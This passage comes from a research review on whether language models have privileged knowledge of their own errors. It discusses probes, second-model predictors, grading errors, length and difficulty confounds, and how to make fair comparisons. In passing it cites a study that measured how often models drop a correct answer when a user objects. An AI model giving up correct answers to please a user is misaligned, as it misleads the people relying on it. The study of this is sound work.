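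The actual outside probes scored near 0.5, so any reversal was much weaker than this. But the self-probes' leads were also small, averaging 0.022 over the three smaller models and three factual sets. A reversal that lowered the outside probes' scores by 0.01 would account for almost half of that. Some model-specific signal probably exists, because a reversal can happen only if the outside model's hidden states reflect that model's own strengths, but the disagreement test probably exaggerates the signal's size. Over all factual questions, the same nine leads averaged 0.003, which is closer to what a company would gain in ordinary use by probing its own model. That figure slightly understates the self-probe's advantage, because the self-probe was compared with the best of several outside probes.

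In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues respond to a related objection, that the questions on which models disagree are simply harder. They argue that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the outside probes got worse by more. This is a reasonable answer about difficulty, but it doesn't rule out a reversed signal, which would also hurt the outside probes more.

They also trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to invert the outside model's signal. This prevents an unfair advantage for the outside probes but not the unfair disadvantage. One could test for that disadvantage by choosing questions on which the target and a second model disagree, then probing a third model that played no part in the choice. An embedding model would also work, because it doesn't answer questions and so has no correct or incorrect answers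 of its own for a probe to detect. Across all factual questions, self-probes had only a small lead over an embedding model.

Grading errors also matter more on disagreements. A program marked the factual answers by looking for an accepted name in the text. If it wrongly marked 3% of each model's answers, about a quarter of the apparent disagreements could come from grading mistakes. A self-probe might then gain a small advantage by predicting how its own model will phrase a name.

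### Why facts might differ from mathematics

Ashuach and colleagues think that the factual signal comes from memory. Whether a model can name the founders of a small museum depends on what it saw in training, which another model can't infer from the question. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any capable model can assess from the problem itself.

The layer results fit this explanation. On factual disagreements, the self-probes had no lead in the early layers, which mostly represent the wording of the question. A lead appeared around layers 10 to 15, where other research has located factual recall, and grew toward the end of the network. At the best layer, the lead was between 0.03 and 0.08 for the three smaller models. On mathematics, the self-probes had no consistent lead at any depth, and on GSM1K the outside probes were better at most depths.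 Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. They suggest changing the hidden states along the probe's direction to see whether the model recalls more or fewer facts.

Much of what the probes detect seems to be familiarity with names and topics. In another test, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the target's hidden states for the shortened text. These probes achieved about three-quarters of the original probes' improvement over guessing on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, and about half on Mintaka, but did no better than chance on GSM1K. In MATH, a word such as "eigenvalue" is a strong clue to a problem's difficulty. Another model can estimate some of the target's familiarity, because a famous person is likely to be familiar to every model.

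GSM1K had only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of models, too few to detect a lead of 0.02, so the mathematics result depends mostly on MATH, which had more than 2,500. More importantly, the probes read the hidden states before the model began its working, so they would miss any privileged knowledge about a slip made during the working. Kale found that models were much better at judging their mathematics after answering, which suggests that this later stage matters.

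Longer reasoning may also make the questions a model finds hard differ more from those other solvers find hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes on hidden states from before the answer to predict both how hard people found contest mathematics questions and whether a model would succeed. As GPT-OSS, an open model, reasoned more, the difficulty the probe predicted for it matched human difficulty less closely. Other reasoning models might still find the same questions hard, so an outside model could still predict its errors well.

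*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined the early part of the answer, using a model that passes its text through the same layers several times. Among 412 answers that had not yet stated a conclusion after 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. This gap is not strong evidence of privileged knowledge, because only 45 of the answers were wrong and simple features are a weak stand-in for an outside reader. The hidden states had no advantage across questions over a fine-tuned language model that read the visible text, though some signal remained for comparing two answers to the same question.

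### Similarity and self-prediction

Even if a model knows more about its own errors than other models do, getting that advantage might not require access to the model itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out that a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it should predict itself best even with no special access. The study asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared their replies with the probabilities each model gave the sentences. Some of the models differed only in their random seed, and a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of models that differed from it only in this way.

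Ashuach and colleagues' three main models come from three different companies, so each model's lead in predicting its own errors on factual questions could partly reflect how different the other models are from it. A reader from the same family as the target might close some of the gap. What such a reader knows about the target's errors would not be privileged knowledge, but it could be very useful to a customer. Google, for example, offers both closed Gemini models and open Gemma models, but none of these studies tested whether Gemma is an especially good reader for Gemini.

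Studies of whether models can predict their own behavior disagree too. They are only indirect evidence about whether models know their own errors, because a model could know what it will answer without knowing whether the answer is right. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behavior and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own.

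Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did find a self-advantage. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

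$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For the three best models in each of five families, this was 30% to 36% with the model's own explanation and 28% to 33% with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The advantage was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in every family, which corresponds to roughly one point of prediction accuracy. Some of the advantage may come from private reasoning, which a model can use when it explains itself. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage of 1.7 points. All the substitute explanations came from other families, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage comes from self-knowledge or from similarity between models in the same family.

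Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found almost no self-advantage when models described their general tendencies. They asked models from six companies to predict their own behavior, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behavior at only 0.24 on average. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it about as well, at 0.28. A model's predictions fitted its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behavior.

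These two results are compatible because an explanation concerns one decision the model has just made, while a tendency shows up only across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the model represents a tendency. A confidence estimate for one answer is more like an explanation, so their result doesn't rule out that a model has privileged knowledge of its individual errors.

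One of the nine tests did measure correctness, comparing how often each model was right in different subjects. Only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to one model. The average accuracy of the other models correlated at 0.83 with the target's accuracy, compared with 0.43 for the target's own predictions. A customer who wants to know which subjects a model is weak in would therefore learn more from other models' test results than from asking the model itself.

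## When do the tests themselves mislead?

A method can have a high AUROC without detecting what its designers think it detects. For example, a probe may pick up answer length, and a correctness predictor may only recognize hard questions. Faulty labels can also make a poor method look good. These problems can favor one side in a comparison between a second model and the target's own confidence.

### Errors in the grading

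Most researchers have a program or a language model mark the answers, because paying people to mark thousands of them is expensive. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 relied on automatic marking, and that only 14 of those checked the marks against human judgments.

ROUGE-L, a common grading program, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer. Its score combines the fraction of the answer's words that are in that sequence with the fraction of the reference's words that are. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29, because five of its six words are not in the reference. The program would mark this correct answer wrong with a pass mark of 0.3, which some studies use.

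Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that the harm from such mistakes depends on whether they are related to the confidence scores. The argument has four steps:

1. AUROC depends on pairs of answers, one marked right and one marked wrong.
2. If the grader makes mistakes, some of these pairs really contain two right answers or two wrong ones, and a few are the wrong way round.
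3. Suppose the mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence scores. In pairs of two right or two wrong answers, the one marked right then has the higher confidence half the time. This pulls every method's AUROC toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of the methods should stay the same.
4. Now suppose the grader tends to mark right answers wrong when a method gives them low confidence. These mistakes agree with the method, so its AUROC comes out too high. Other methods don't get the same benefit, so the ranking can change.

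Step 3 simplifies to a short formula. If $A$ is the true AUROC, $r$ is the share of answers marked right that are right, and $w$ is the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong, then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (r + w - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

Random grading errors lower the measured AUROC more when the target is accurate. Suppose a grader gets 10% of its marks wrong at random and the true AUROC is 0.80. If the target is right half the time, 90% of the answers marked right are right ($r$ = 0.9), 90% of those marked wrong are wrong ($w$ = 0.9), and the measured AUROC is 0.74. If the target is right 90% of the time, half of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.65.

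Grading errors related to length are worse. Suppose a target model gives four short answers and four long ones, and half of each are right. The grader marks both correct long answers wrong, as ROUGE-L did with "Canberra". Suppose also that we are comparing two methods, one that bases its confidence only on length and one that is perfect.

| Answers | Grader's mark | Confidence based on length | Perfect confidence |
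|---|---|---|---|
| Two short, right | Right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two short, wrong | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Two long, right | Wrong | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two long, wrong | Wrong | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With true labels, the AUROC is 0.50 for the length method and 1.00 for the perfect one. With the grader's labels, both score 0.83.

Many uncertainty methods also depend on answer length. For example, the probability of a whole answer falls with every token. Santilli and colleagues compared eight methods on four sets of questions, using four open models with about 7 billion parameters and seven ways of grading. When the grader compared words or text embeddings, answer length alone was competitive with the uncertainty methods. When a language model did the grading, length ranked last. Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them most closely.

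In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the choice of labels greatly changed how well perplexity seemed to detect errors in Mistral 7B's answers to questions from Google searches. The AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels but 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. (The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the ROUGE-L score, the drop is 31%.) For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.709 to 0.700. Showing the models five example answers usually narrowed the gap between the two kinds of label, presumably because their answers then looked more like the references.

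The same study found that simple measures of answer length could match or beat semantic entropy. This is hard to reconcile with Santilli and colleagues' test, in which length ranked last. Length may be a real sign of error for some models and prompts, but whether or not it is, a new method should have to outperform it.

A limit on answer length can also create false errors. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, only 60.6% of answers to school-level math problems counted as correct when the limit was 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the scoring program could read were correct. Many of the original errors were probably unfinished answers.

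### Can better graders solve the problem?

Language models are usually better graders than programs that compare words, but their grades vary with the model and the prompt. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that with a single model as judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC could reach 0.04. That is larger than many of the differences between methods in earlier sections, although methods that share a judge also share some of this error. Averaging the AUROC over four judges roughly halved the variation, and using more than about ten added little benefit.

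Researchers can also choose a grader that favors their method. When Ielanskyi and colleagues did this deliberately, answer length ranked among the top three methods 56% of the time, up from 31%. They recommend including tasks with exact grading, such as programs that must pass a set of tests. Exact grading is a useful check because averaging over judges doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Ilia and Aziz found that even a fairly accurate grader can distort a comparison of uncertainty methods. They collected human marks for 100 answers in each of 12 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, the best of seven methods. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 with good automatic graders and 0.70 with mediocre ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the worst method's AUROC rose from 0.67 to an average of 0.96 with bad graders. Random errors only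 pull scores toward 0.5, so that rise suggests that the graders' mistakes were correlated with the method's scores.

Some of the fall for the best methods is expected, because a method chosen for agreeing best with one set of labels will usually agree less well with another. But Ilia and Aziz found that graders of similar accuracy produced different rankings of the methods. They therefore recommend checking whether a grader's labels rank the methods in the same order as human labels do. A small sample of human labels was enough to tell good graders from bad ones.

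Second-model methods carry an extra risk when the same model also grades the answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that the model's confidence estimates may then look better than they are, because its grading mistakes can match its confidence scores. A customer who uses a GPT model to check answers should therefore have a person or a different system grade the test set.

### Visible features of the answer

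Even with perfect labels, a probe may rely on features that anyone can see in the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small language models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. They compared probes on the models' hidden states with a classifier that used ten visible features, such as the answer's length, format and completeness.

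The conclusions were first graded by keyword. In tests on new material, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. Two frontier models then graded the conclusions more carefully, and the share graded right fell from 15.7% to 5.5% under the strict standard. With the new grades, the visible features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for a model with 4 billion parameters. Combining the features with the probe didn't help.

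These models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which is easy to see without reading any hidden states. The exact AUROCs are uncertain because so few answers were right, but there is no sign that the probes detected anything beyond these visible failures.

A user could still benefit from such features, which take very little compute, but they may not work on another model. A frontier model probably writes a complete conclusion whether or not it is right, so a probe that had learned to recognize fragments would be useless there.

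Methods that use a second model need the same baseline, because the second model sees only text. Hayes and colleagues' predictor, Pinocchio, clearly beat a baseline that combined answer length and stated confidence, but a baseline with more features might have come closer.

To remove visible clues, Villuri and colleagues designed a task in which the model answered only YES or NO to whether a possible conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. They tested each probe on a form of argument missing from its training data.

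Qwen3-0.6B said YES every time, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was also available from the model's output, where the difference between the scores for YES and NO had an AUROC of 0.887. For Qwen3-8B, the probe reached 0.989 and the output scores 0.980, so someone with token probabilities would have gained almost nothing from a probe.

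Another control removed the premises, so the probe could use only how plausible the conclusion sounded, and its AUROC was still 0.817. Much of the signal therefore didn't depend on whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The results come from artificial tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters, but the control is easy to copy. Hayes and colleagues did something similar when they left Pinocchio's question blank.

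### Recognizing hard questions

A predictor can also score well by learning which questions are hard. Suppose a target gets three of four answers right on an easy question and one of four right on a hard one. A predictor gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.2. Its AUROC is 0.75 over all eight answers but 0.5 among answers to the same question, because those answers all have the same score.

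To measure the second number, researchers sample several answers to each question and compare right answers only with wrong answers to the same question, so that difficulty is the same for both. Xi and colleagues' probe and Pinocchio both did worse on this measure, as earlier sections described.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested the probe described in the previous section, which uses the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning. In the first test, on logic puzzles, the probe easily beat a baseline of token confidence, but that baseline included no facts about the puzzles. A second test used 1,164 new puzzles and added such facts to the baseline, such as each puzzle's length and the number of steps in its proof.

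| What the predictor used | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states still added 0.053 to the stronger baseline, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline was also unusually strong because it used the correct answer, which nobody would know for a new question.

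When a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared, the probe still scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. But a classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%, so the information was also in the text. The probe and the classifier both seem to have detected answers that the model was about to rush. In most pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, and in the rest, the probe did no better than guessing. On school-level math and on a second version of the model, the same comparison gave results too close to chance to show an effect.

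A method that scores low within questions can still be useful, since knowing that a question is hard helps someone decide whether to check the answer. The within-question comparison leaves out every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, including those on which it repeats the same error. It mainly shows whether a method can choose between conflicting answers to the same question.

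If researchers have only one answer per question, they can compare the probe with predictors that use only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses four such baselines. The simplest counts the words in the question, and the strongest also uses the question's subject and a person's estimate of its difficulty. The paper credits a probe only for beating the best of the four.

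This control matters especially for questions about recent events. If a test mixes famous old facts with events after the model's training, a probe can predict errors by detecting dates. Kazei's 784 questions therefore included obscure older facts that the model had probably seen in training but often got wrong.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline. It was 3.0 points better on older questions and 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. All these differences were within the normal variation between test runs. The same method found a clear signal for whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, with a lead of 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. This makes sense because refusing is the model's own behavior, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

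The correctness signal sometimes remains. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B's probe beat the best baseline by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Most of the Llama probe's advantage over always guessing the more common outcome also carried over to other question sets. A probe's success on one model family is therefore weak evidence that probes will work on another. Kazei's probes used hidden states from before the model began its answer, so they would miss any signal that appeared later.

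### Being right and believing one is right

A probe may also detect whether the target model judges its own answer to be right, which usually but not always matches whether the answer is right. Suppose a target model gives 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones and, when asked to judge them, accepts 85% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. A probe that only copies these judgments has an AUROC of 0.85, even though it ranks all 75 wrong answers that the model accepts above all 75 right answers that the model rejects.

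Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested for this with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics and on questions about actors in films. The procedure was:

1. Sample eight answers to each question, and keep one right and one wrong answer from questions that have both.
2. Ask the model in a separate prompt whether it believes each answer is correct. Keep only pairs where it gives a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 both times.
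3. Subtract the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers. This gives a direction that should point toward correctness, and it uses no information about the model's judgments.
4. Take the direction from one subject and use it to score answers from the other. Compare only wrong answers that the model accepts with right answers that it rejects.

In all eight tests, the direction tended to score wrong but accepted answers higher than right but rejected ones, with a probability between 0.567 and 0.874. If it tracked correctness, the right answers would score higher. In one of Lu's examples of an accepted error, a model says 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives a probability of 0.86 that this is correct.

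Lu also used the judgments to split the direction into a correctness part and a self-judgment part. The self-judgment part carried over between subjects, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness part had AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441, all worse than guessing.

These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary use. The choice of cases affects the result, as it does with questions on which two models disagree, because any evidence that the probe shares with the model's judgment must be misleading in these cases. Lu also studied only confident judgments on questions that the model got right some of the time but not always. A more flexible probe might do better than one based on a difference of averages.

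The finding still fits the earlier result that Xi and colleagues' probe gave high scores to errors that the model kept repeating. It also suggests comparing a probe with asking the model whether its answer is right. If the probe does no better, it may just be a harder way to get the same assessment. A probe on a reader model could likewise reflect the reader's own assessment. That assessment would be more useful if the reader and target had different misconceptions, but Lu tested only models judging their own answers.

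### What should a fair comparison report?

A comparison between stated confidence, probes on the target and second-model methods should meet these conditions:

- Every method scores the same answers from the same target. Xu and colleagues' comparison with commercial models doesn't meet this condition, because each system judged its own answers.
- Every method uses the same labels, from a grader that isn't one of the methods. People should mark a sample of the answers to check that the grader ranks the methods correctly.
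- The test uses questions that were not in the training data, with separate results for new datasets. All answers to one question must stay together in either the training or the test data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because related examples appeared in both. Confidence intervals should also treat the question as the unit, because answers to the same question are not independent.
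- The results include simple baselines, such as answer length, features of the question and the target's own yes/no verdict. If the target returns token probabilities, they belong here too. Where there are several answers per question, AUROC within questions shows how much depends on difficulty.
- AUROC comes with a measure of calibration, such as the Brier score. If one method gets to adjust its probabilities using marked answers, the others should too, as the comparison of Pinocchio with stated confidence showed.
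- Methods have equal numbers of marked answers and model calls, or the results show how performance changes with each. Answers used to choose a prompt, layer or weight count as marked answers. A reader that takes one pass should face a version of self-consistency with a similar cost, as well as one with ten samples.
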